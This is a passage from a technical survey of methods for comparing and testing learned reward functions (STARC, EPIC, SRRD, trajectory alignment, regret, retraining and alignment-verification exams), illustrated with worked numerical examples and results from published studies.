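1. **Canonicalise.** A function c rewrites each reward function R in a standard form. It must be linear, it may change R only by shaping and redistribution, and it must give two reward functions the same form exactly when they differ only in those ways.
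2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm n. This removes differences of scale. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. **Measure.** Calculate the distance between the two normalised functions, using a norm or any measure that always stays within constant factors of one.

Different choices of c, n and the final measure give different STARC distances. The simplest way to canonicalise is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

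c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that a fixed baseline policy would earn from state s under R. The baseline can be any policy, including one that acts at random. The formula gives the benefit of taking action a once and then following the baseline, compared with following it from the start. It averages only over possible next states, so rewards for impossible transitions don't affect the result.

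To see it work, open the road in both directions again and use a baseline policy that picks A or B at random. We can compare the original function with the shaped version from the last section, and with a "switching" function that gives 1 for every change of state and 0 for staying. Under the original function, V is 5 in both states. Under the shaped one, it is 5 in A and −5 in B, so the canonicalised reward for moving from A to B is

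10 − 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5

Here are all the canonicalised rewards:

| Transition | Original | Shaped | Switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the ordinary Euclidean norm, each column already has size 1. The distance between the original and shaped functions is zero. The original and switching functions differ by 1 in two places, so their distance is √2, or about 1.41. On this scale, exact opposites are 2 apart.

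The minimal-norm variant canonicalises R by picking the smallest of all the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. If size is measured by a weighted Euclidean norm, there is always exactly one smallest function. This variant gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it took too much computation. In the two-state example, it also gives a distance of 1.41 between the original and switching functions.

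### Two guarantees and a uniqueness result

Let R₁ be the true reward function, R₂ the learned one, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) the expected total rewards of a policy π under each. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because the learned function rates π₂ at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC distance d in a given environment, there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

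The left side is the true reward lost by the switch. The bracket is the difference in true reward between the best and worst possible policies. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned function is therefore guaranteed to lose at most a small share of that difference. This guarantee covers any pair of policies, so it still applies if training stops at a mediocre one, whereas the EPIC theorem in the last section concerns only optimal policies.

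The other guarantee is a lower bound. There is also a positive constant L such that some switch the learned function accepts loses at least

L × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A large distance always means that, in this environment, the learned reward function could rate a policy at least as highly as one that is much better under the true reward function. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy makes each transition, counting later transitions less. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in which policies get better. If the true and learned directions differ, there are two policies that the learned function rates equally but the true function rates differently, and the difference in their true ratings grows with the angle between the directions.

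Skalse and colleagues also show that any two distances with both guarantees are within a constant factor of each other. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

In practice, the constant factors can matter a great deal. Suppose a learner has produced two candidates for the original function in the two-state example. One is the switching function, and the other gives 1 for staying in either state and 0 for moving. Their VAL distances from the truth depend on the baseline policy:

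| Baseline policy | Distance to "switching" | Distance to "staying" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Always choose A | 0.81 | 1.83 |
| Always choose B | 1.83 | 0.81 |

All three are valid STARC distances with both guarantees, but they rank the candidates differently. The theorems ensure that they treat the same functions as exactly equivalent, and that if one distance shrinks to zero, the others do too. The ranking of imperfect functions can still depend on the baseline policy, so a researcher should choose the baseline before seeing the results, or report results for several baselines.

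The theorems also give no general values for U and L. To turn a distance of 0.1 into a limit on losses, someone would have to work out the constant for that environment and that version of STARC.

### The dispute over EPIC's guarantees

According to Skalse and colleagues, EPIC has neither guarantee, but Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits regret. Both results are correct because the two groups measure regret against different quantities. Gleave and colleagues' limit is proportional to the size of the true rewards, including rewards for moves that never happen. Skalse and colleagues compare the loss with the difference between the best and worst policies.

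The one-way road shows that the EPIC distance can be small even when the learned function leads to a large loss of reward. Suppose the true function gives 1 for each step that ends in B, the learned function gives −1 for it, and both give 100 for the forbidden move from B to A. An agent that starts in A should go to B at once and earn 10 in total, but an agent that optimizes the learned function stays in A forever and earns nothing. The EPIC distance is still only 0.02, because the shared reward of 100 dominates the correlation.

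This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' theorem. The forbidden reward raises the average size of the true rewards to 50, so the theorem limits the loss to about 630. The real loss of 10 is well within that limit, but the limit is too loose to show whether the learned function is safe in this environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of functions like this exist for EPIC in every environment, even those where all moves are possible, because redistribution can have the same effect as the forbidden reward. They also extend Gleave and colleagues' result from optimal policies to any pair of policies, as long as differences are still measured relative to the size of the rewards.

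EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret under either way of measuring it. In one of their examples, an action in state 1 can lead back to state 1 or on to state 2. One reward function gives 1 for returning to state 1 and a small positive reward for moving to state 2. The other swaps these two rewards, and all other rewards are zero in both. Whatever the transition probabilities, both functions reward taking this action as often and as early as possible, so they rank policies the same way in every environment. Yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

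For a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues' measure is better, since the size of a reward that nobody can earn is irrelevant to how serious a loss is. But EPIC's result for the one-way road makes some sense, because if the road opened in both directions, the true and learned functions would lead to the same behaviour, with the agent going back and forth to collect the 100.

### How well the distances track regret

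Skalse and colleagues compared more than 200 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and final measure on the 49,152 pairs of reward functions from the last section. The environments had 32 states, four actions and random dynamics. To get pairs at many distances, the researchers moved from one random function to another in 16 steps. They defined regret as the share of attainable reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong function, averaged over both directions.

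This table shows the correlations with regret. The last two columns cover only combinations that include the normalisation step.

| Canonicalisation | Euclidean norm throughout | Best combination | Worst combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| EPIC | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| DARD | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| VAL, removing only shaping | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

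VAL's main advantage is that it works reasonably well with every norm, while the other methods can fail almost completely with an unsuitable one. The differences between methods are small with the best norms, which weight each transition by its probability and so remove impossible transitions from the comparison. The other methods can therefore get much of the benefit of using the dynamics through the norm.

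The test also cannot show DARD's main strength, because it uses random reward functions. Learned reward functions are usually less accurate on impossible moves than on possible ones, but random ones are not.

Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four other functions:

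| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- |
| The true reward with shaping | 0.90 |
| A version with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random function | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. The researchers suspect that sampling noise inflates the estimates, because the calculation adds up absolute differences. Someone who saw only a distance of 0.90 for a learned function might think it was badly wrong when it was perfect. Including a shaped copy of the true reward, as they did, shows how large a distance noise alone can produce.

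### What STARC requires

Calculating a STARC distance requires the environment's dynamics, or at least a simulator to sample from. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover the robot arm.

Another drawback is the need to compute the baseline policy's value function, V. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that this can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances should make unnecessary. The objection is fair for large environments with many unrelated reward functions, but it matters less for value systems with a shared grounding. Because canonicalisation is linear, a researcher can compute one V for each value and combine the results for any set of weights. With three values, three calculations are enough to compare thousands of weightings.

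The formula for EPIC distances between value weights then also works for STARC if VAL's canonicalised rewards replace EPIC's. These rewards measure how much better or worse each available action is for each value. An error in the weights therefore adds to the distance only to the extent that the available actions force the agent to trade one value against another.

This dependence on the agent's options is also a risk. On the one-way road, the STARC distance between the original and switching functions is zero, since under both functions the agent can only do better by going to B sooner. When the road opens in both directions, the distance rises to 1.41. An agent trained on the switching function would then alternate between the states and earn about 5.3 in true reward instead of 10. If all transitions are equally common, the EPIC distance is 0.71 in both cases, so it would have shown the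 difference before the road opened.

Skalse and colleagues say that researchers can use the dynamics of the environment where they intend to apply the learned function. That works if they know the new dynamics. For a driver's value system that has to work in cities nobody has chosen yet, it would make sense to report EPIC as well, or to calculate STARC distances for several road networks.

### When data on transitions are sparse

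EPIC and DARD can also fail to remove all of the shaping when researchers have rewards for only some of the transitions. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make only about 400 different moves. If a program adds up the rewards it has but divides by the full number of transitions it was meant to average over, the missing rewards count as zero, and part of the shaping remains.

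Nyanhongo and colleagues show the effect in an example with eight states. They shaped the same reward 1,000 times, each time with different random potentials, and canonicalised each version with EPIC. The results should all be identical. Their standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with about three quarters missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds more terms to the canonicalisation:

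C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is a state that follows s′, and S₂ is a state that follows s. S₃ and S₄ are the starting and next states of all the sampled transitions, while S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The first three averages resemble EPIC's but use only next states that really follow. They leave some shaping behind, which the other four averages cancel. Only the last two averages can involve transitions that the agent never makes, and each also includes some that it does make.

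Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping that remains when data are missing. The limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. This comparison favours SRRD because the limits express the remaining shaping relative to the largest possible canonicalised reward, which grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has twice as many terms as DARD, which could by itself explain why its limit is half as high.

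The experiments are better evidence. The researchers took samples from a reward function and a shaped copy of it, so the true distance was zero. On grids of 400 squares, SRRD's estimate came close to zero with much less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function belonged to. For each of several agents, they produced many reward functions, some by hand and others by inverse reinforcement learning. They then assigned each test function to the agent whose known functions were closest. Across seven settings and four ways of obtaining the rewards, SRRD was the most accurate distance in 23 of 28 cases, though often by only one or two percentage points.

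This kind of test could be useful for value systems because it doesn't require knowing the true reward function. Researchers could learn a driver's values twice, from separate sets of trips, and check whether the two results are closer to each other than to other drivers' results. Success would show that the method picks up stable differences between drivers, but not that the values are right, because a method that learned each driver's habits instead of their values could also tell the drivers apart.

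### Comparing rankings of trajectories

A simpler approach skips canonicalisation and compares how two reward functions rank whole trajectories. Calarina Muslimani and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings:

coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. All the trajectories must start in the same state. If they also run to the end of the task, shaping changes every total by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking either.

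With weights of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, our driver ranks the highway first, the city second and the country road third. A learner that estimates equal weights also puts the highway first but reverses the other two. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so the coefficient is 0.33, even though the learner would recommend the right route.

When there are no ties, the coefficient equals 1 minus twice the discordance that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for value systems. In the worst case in Roadworld, the learned value system agrees with the true one on 95% of trajectory pairs, which would give a coefficient of about 0.90.

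Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient to evaluate learned reward functions instead of training policies on them. Their method uses language models to suggest features for a reward function, then learns the features' weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. They tested it on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. Training a policy in these simulations takes a lot of computation, and finding the best one is impractical. They argue that the coefficient is also more informative than a policy's score, because it covers the whole ranking of trajectories and not just the top.

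In the harder version of the test, a language model gave preferences based on a realistic description of the goals. For one of the insulin reward functions, the method reached an average coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly. For one of the traffic functions, the method's coefficient was near zero, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the function directly.

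These results show how well the learned functions rank the 500 test trajectories, which came from policies at different stages of training on the true reward. A policy trained on a learned function might reach situations that none of these trajectories contain. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the learned function for the reaching robot would have had a coefficient of about 0.93 without ties, yet the robot trained on it usually failed. Even when the coefficient is high, finding out what an agent will do with the learned reward requires training a policy on it.

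### The need for a known answer

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all measure the distance between two reward functions, so they can show that a learned function is correct only when it is compared with the true one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only a trusted ranking of trajectories.

In simulations with planted weights, the true weights are known, so researchers could compute these distances. The Roadworld drivers behaved exactly as the learned weights predicted, although many of those weights were wrong. A STARC distance would show how much the errors affect the ranking of all policies in that network, which the usual measures don't show.

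With real people, the closest substitute is to compare how they rank trajectories with the learned ranking. This is much like testing predictions on held-out choices, and people's inconsistency limits both methods. Its advantage is that researchers can choose trajectories that separate the values, including trips that nobody in the data has taken.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, which Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave proposed in 2022. They use shaping to turn a learned reward function into an equivalent one that is easier to interpret, then display it for a person to inspect. Someone looking at a map of the rewards might notice that a driver's supposed concern for fuel was really a dislike of the city centre. This method depends on the person's judgement, but it doesn't require knowing the true reward function.

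## Acting on the learned values and testing them in new situations

People often want to learn a value system so that a machine can act on it. Researchers can test this use directly by training a policy on the learned reward function and comparing the true reward it earns with the most that any policy could earn. Unlike a reward distance, this test detects only errors that change what the machine does.

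### Regret as a test

Let J(π) be the total true reward that policy π earns on average. If π\* is the best policy for the true reward function and π̂ is the policy trained on the learned one, then

regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

With a true efficiency weight of 2/3, the driver's city route is worth −1.87 and the highway −1.80. An app that learned a weight of 0.50 picks the highway, so its regret is zero. An app that learned 0.74 picks the city route, which is worse by 0.07 per trip.

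Gleave and colleagues point out that regret can be high even when the learned reward function is right, because the training algorithm may fail to find a good policy for it. Researchers can check for this by training a second policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, then scoring both policies with both reward functions. If the second policy earns more learned reward than π̂, training fell short, since a well-trained π̂ would earn the most learned reward. If π̂ earns more learned reward but less true reward than the second policy, the learned reward function is wrong, as it was for Tien and colleagues' robots.

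Low regret can mislead too because, as Gleave and colleagues also note, the machine may wrongly rank the options it doesn't take. The app with a learned weight of 0.50 has no regret while the highway is open. If the highway closes, the app picks the country road instead of the city, and the driver loses 0.10 per trip.

### A society of simulated agents

In a 2026 study of simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured how well learned value systems predicted held-out preferences and how well policies based on those systems performed. The program had to learn a shared grounding, sort the agents into groups with similar weights, and find a policy for each group.

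One of the two settings was Firefighters, with professionalism and proximity as the values. The society had 15 agents, three for each of five sets of weights. The researchers recorded 200 trajectories per agent, 80% from a nearly optimal policy and the rest from random moves. Each agent then compared 200 pairs of trajectories on each value and 200 pairs overall. Half the comparisons were for training and half for testing.

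The researchers compared three methods:

- **Fixed comparisons.** The program learns the grounding, groups and weights from the training comparisons. A standard algorithm then trains policies on the result.
- **An existing method, PbMORL.** The program learns rewards and policies together and keeps requesting new comparisons of what the policies do. It can request judgements for any set of weights, including weights that no agent has.
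- **Their own method, SVSL-P.** The program starts with the fixed comparisons, then also requests new ones as the policies develop. Each agent only has to judge by its own value system and its own understanding of each value.

**Measuring a set of policies.** A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. The driver's three routes are all on the front, because each faster route uses more fuel.

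Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers. With two values, it is the area covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed poor reference point to each policy's scores, counting overlaps once. With a reference point of −3 on both values, the driver's three routes cover an area of 2.07, which falls to 1.75 without the highway.

Maximum utility loss is the most that any set of weights could lose because the learned policies are not as good as the true front:

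maximum utility loss = largest value, over all weights, of (best total on the true front − best total among the learned policies)

If an app included only the city and country routes, a driver with an efficiency weight of 0.61 would lose the most by not taking the highway, 0.13.

These are the Firefighters results, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Held-out preferences matched | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss | Loss using only the final groups' policies |
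| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the true reward | – | 40.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 0.0 | 45.1 | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 35.4 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 39.0 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The first two learning methods predict preferences about equally well, but their losses differ by a factor of almost 70. Their predictions alone would give no reason to expect this difference.

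A loss of 45 is close to the worst possible. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, a run lasts at most 50 moves, and the best runs take only about ten. The best total is about 10 at most, so the failed policies must have earned roughly −35 or less. They probably spent most of the run on pointless moves, such as preparing equipment that was already prepared, which earns −1 on both values. The learned function may have given such moves a slightly positive reward, in which case a firefighter could collect more learned reward by never finishing the job. Errors this small would change few comparisons between recorded trajectories.

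Poor training is a less likely explanation, because the same algorithm found good policies when trained on the true reward. But the study doesn't report how much learned reward the failed policies earned, so poor training remains possible.

**Where the improvement came from.** Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that comparisons of the policies' own behaviour steer the learned reward towards situations that matter. That is plausible, but the methods also used very different amounts of data. According to the published settings, SVSL-P requested judgements from 11 agents on 300 pairs of trajectories after every 500 moves, for 200,000 moves. This gave it about 1.3 million overall comparisons, while the method with fixed comparisons had 1,500. PbMORL requested about 1.5 million. Testing a version with a million comparisons of old trajectories would show how much the source of the comparisons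 matters. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer requests.

In the other simulation, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumps (comfort). There were 28 agents with 14 sets of weights.

| Method | Held-out preferences matched | Comfort comparisons matched | Maximum utility loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
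| Fixed comparisons | 77.1% | 62.8% | 14.8 |
| PbMORL | 89.0% | 64.9% | 1.10 |
| SVSL-P | 90.8% | 74.8% | 1.15 |

Here PbMORL and SVSL-P are practically tied on loss, since the results varied by about 0.5 between runs. The true front is unknown, so the researchers measured losses against policies trained on the true reward, and those policies may not be the best possible.

PbMORL learned comfort poorly. Its comfort score agreed with the agents in only 65% of comparisons, and random guessing would agree in about half. Its policies were still nearly as good as the reference, so low regret is weak evidence that a program has learned what each value means.

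Maximum utility loss also doesn't measure whether each agent gets the right policy. For every set of weights, it uses the best learned policy, even if the program would have assigned that agent a different one. A more direct test would calculate each agent's regret under its own group's policy.

**Different value systems with the same policy.** SVSL-P sometimes learned two value systems that ranked trajectories differently but led to the same policy. In the three-route example, drivers with efficiency weights of 0.5 and 0.7 both take the highway, but the first group prefers the country road to the city and the second prefers the city. Merging the groups would make no difference while the highway is open, but would give one group the wrong route if it closed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether a program should merge such groups. Testing behaviour in one environment can't settle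 this, because the two value systems have the same regret there.

### Training a new agent on the same reward

In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the original policies learned with two reward functions performed well, but new policies trained on the same functions performed badly. A new agent starts by behaving randomly, so it may go to places that the original policy no longer visits and where the reward function is wrong.

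McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) use retraining to test learned reward functions in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains during reward learning the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips that judges compare. They then freeze the reward function, train a new agent (the relearner) on it from scratch, and score both agents with the true reward.

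Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with simulated judges that followed the Bradley-Terry model. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each.

More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good clips, so the learner gets little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A beginner needs that part of the reward function. They found no significant effect of this kind in their small grid environments.

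One of those grids had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers rarely went to the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the rewards there, and a single neural network sometimes assigned them very high values. Some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks made different errors in the outer room, so averaging reduced the falsely high values. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so testing the reward functions only on the samplers would not have shown the improvement.

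These were simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the same remedies may not work in larger ones. Later evidence is more encouraging but still mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trains new agents on the results. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new agents were nearly optimal. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when a new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as those earlier agents. This is sensible advice, but a reward function that works only if training stops in time still contains errors that a stronger agent would exploit.

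In the society study, the method with fixed comparisons had to train its policies on a finished reward function, while PbMORL and SVSL-P trained theirs as they learned the reward function. The first method therefore faced a harder test. Training new firefighters on SVSL-P's final reward function would show whether its advantage lasts.

### New environments

A reward function can also fail when the agent's surroundings change. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a function learned from an expert's behaviour in a small grid world. Its output closely matched the true reward on moves from that world, but a map of which parts of the input image influenced the output suggested it had learned a different rule. In a modified world, it would have rewarded an agent for going to an object that destroys the goal, even though that move earns nothing under the true reward.

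Observing agents in several environments can reduce this risk, as the earlier discussion of identifiability explained. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that researchers can check. It applies to two agents that share a reward function, get a bonus for varying their actions and reveal their exact policies. For each action a, take the matrix

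[I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ]

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the agents' discount rates. Stack these matrices for all actions. With n states, the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

The left half of the matrix generates all the shaping terms that have no effect in the first environment, and the right half does the same for the second. Each independent term that both halves generate lowers the rank by one. Both always generate constants, so a rank of 2n − 1 means that they have only constants in common.

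Some environments can never meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is not identifiable from any number of agents if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A driver may enjoy sunny days, but no route brings more of them, so we can't learn this preference from the driver's choices. We also don't need to know it to plan routes. Rolland and colleagues therefore describe when a reward function that fits two agents is good enough for a third environment, which is roughly when the remaining ambiguity makes no difference there.

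**Environments where actions have little effect.** With limited data, a learned reward function can be badly wrong even when the rank condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of an agent that earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with a probability of 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. The rank condition holds, but because actions make almost no difference in either environment, the agent acts nearly at random in both. A reward function with the opposite sign therefore fits its behavior almost as well.

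In a third environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can stay or leave. The true reward function favours staying, and the reversed one favours leaving. With a discount rate of 0.9 and no bonus for varied actions, an agent that always stays earns 9.5 on average from a random start, while one that always leaves earns only 5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward function ε-transferable to a set of environments if its regret is at most ε in every one of them. They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle θ, which measures how much the shaping terms that have no effect in one training environment differ from those that have no effect in the other. As the example shows, this angle can be tiny even if the probabilities in the two environments are quite different. They prove that

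regret in any new environment ≤ ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

Here ε̂ is a limit on how far the observed agents fall short of optimal behaviour under the learned reward function, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the limit on regret four times as high. Because c can be tiny, the limit on regret is often too high to be useful numerically. The practical lesson is to observe agents in environments where the same actions have very different effects. Low regret can be guaranteed for a reward function learned from only one environment only in similar environments.

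They tested this on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square too far. One agent faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. When these training winds were stronger, the learned reward function worked better both under a south wind and on a windless grid with rearranged controls. With almost no wind, the two training environments were nearly the same.

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment to observe next, based on which one should reveal the most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. They tested this method on small random environments with 20 states, using 100 observed trajectories, and measured the worst regret across 1,000 new environments. The training environments either all differed to a similar degree or included some that were alike and some that were very different.

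| Method | Worst regret, evenly different training environments | Worst regret, unevenly different ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the most informative environment | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| Take the environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| Learn a reward function from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Copy behaviour from one environment, with no reward function | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With only one training environment, copying the agent's behaviour worked better than learning its reward function. The learned rewards transferred to new situations only when the learner had seen enough variety, although people often cite such transfer as a reason to learn rewards.

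In a test with mazes, actively selecting the mazes worked as well with 20 trajectories as taking them in turn did with 100. Active selection often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that it is indifferent between the squares it can reach. Villin and colleagues also prove that no amount of data removes errors that none of the training environments can reveal. For example, if time and fuel use always go together in the region where a driver is observed, there could be an error in how much weight the driver is thought to give each.

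### Value alignment verification

Running a machine in many environments can be slow or dangerous. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead look for an exam, like a driving test, that any machine can take and that separates aligned machines from misaligned ones with as few questions as possible. They call a machine ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its policy falls at most ε short of the best possible expected reward under the tester's reward function.

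Suppose the tester and the machine use the same value scores, and the machine always acts optimally for its own weights w′. The machine is certain to behave correctly if, for every best action a and every worse action b in each state,

w′ · (value scores from a − value scores from b) > 0

The scores include everything that follows from the action if the machine then behaves optimally by the tester's standard. The machine passes if its weights satisfy all of these inequalities. The tester can drop the many inequalities that follow from others. The sign is > rather than ≥ so that a machine with zero weight on everything fails, since it would be indifferent between good and bad behaviour.

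An app chooses routes for the driver, whose true weight is 2/3. If the only routes are the city and the highway, one question is enough to test the app, because any app that ranks the highway higher has a weight below 0.73 and will choose correctly. Adding the country road requires a second question, because the app must also rank the highway above that road, which means a weight above 0.43. Adding a coast road that scores −2.9 on efficiency and −0.8 on sustainability requires no third question, because every app with a weight above 0.33 ranks the highway above it, and the second question has already ruled out weights below 0.43.

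An app with a weight of 0.50 passes this exam but, as before, picks the wrong route when the highway closes. A better exam has these two questions:

| Question | Right answer | What it implies about the app's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway or city? | Highway | Below 0.73 |
| City or country road? | City | Above 0.61 |

Every app that passes ranks all four roads in the same order as the driver, so it will choose correctly no matter which of them are closed. A thousand held-out trips with the highway open might never include the second question, because the driver would take the highway every time. But the exam doesn't determine the weight exactly, and an app with a weight of 0.62 could rank a new road differently than the driver would.

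Brown and colleagues suggest combining the requirements of several environments in this way. They also prove that a tester who can build any environment and see the machine's whole policy needs only two test environments to check ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward function needs more experiments as the number of states grows. Checking is easier than learning because the tester already knows the right answer. But each of the two environments may have to contain many separate choices, and few real testers could build them.

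In simulated grid worlds, tests based on the machine's weights or its preferences between trajectories made no mistakes. If the tester can only ask which action a machine would take, the tester can never be certain that a pass is correct, because a machine that acts partly at random may answer differently next time.

Human testers usually can't state their own weights. For this case, Brown and colleagues build the exam from the tester's preferences between trajectories. In a driving simulation with a simulated tester, the best exams classified every machine correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the tester had answered. In a small pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%. The exam can't be more reliable than the tester's answers, because any mistakes in them carry over to it.

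Brown and colleagues consider the shared scores their biggest assumption. An app that has wrongly learned a dislike of the city centre instead of a concern for fuel could still get both answers right in the exam above if that dislike were weak enough. To catch this mistake, the tester would need to suspect the hidden feature and include a route that avoids the city centre but uses more fuel.
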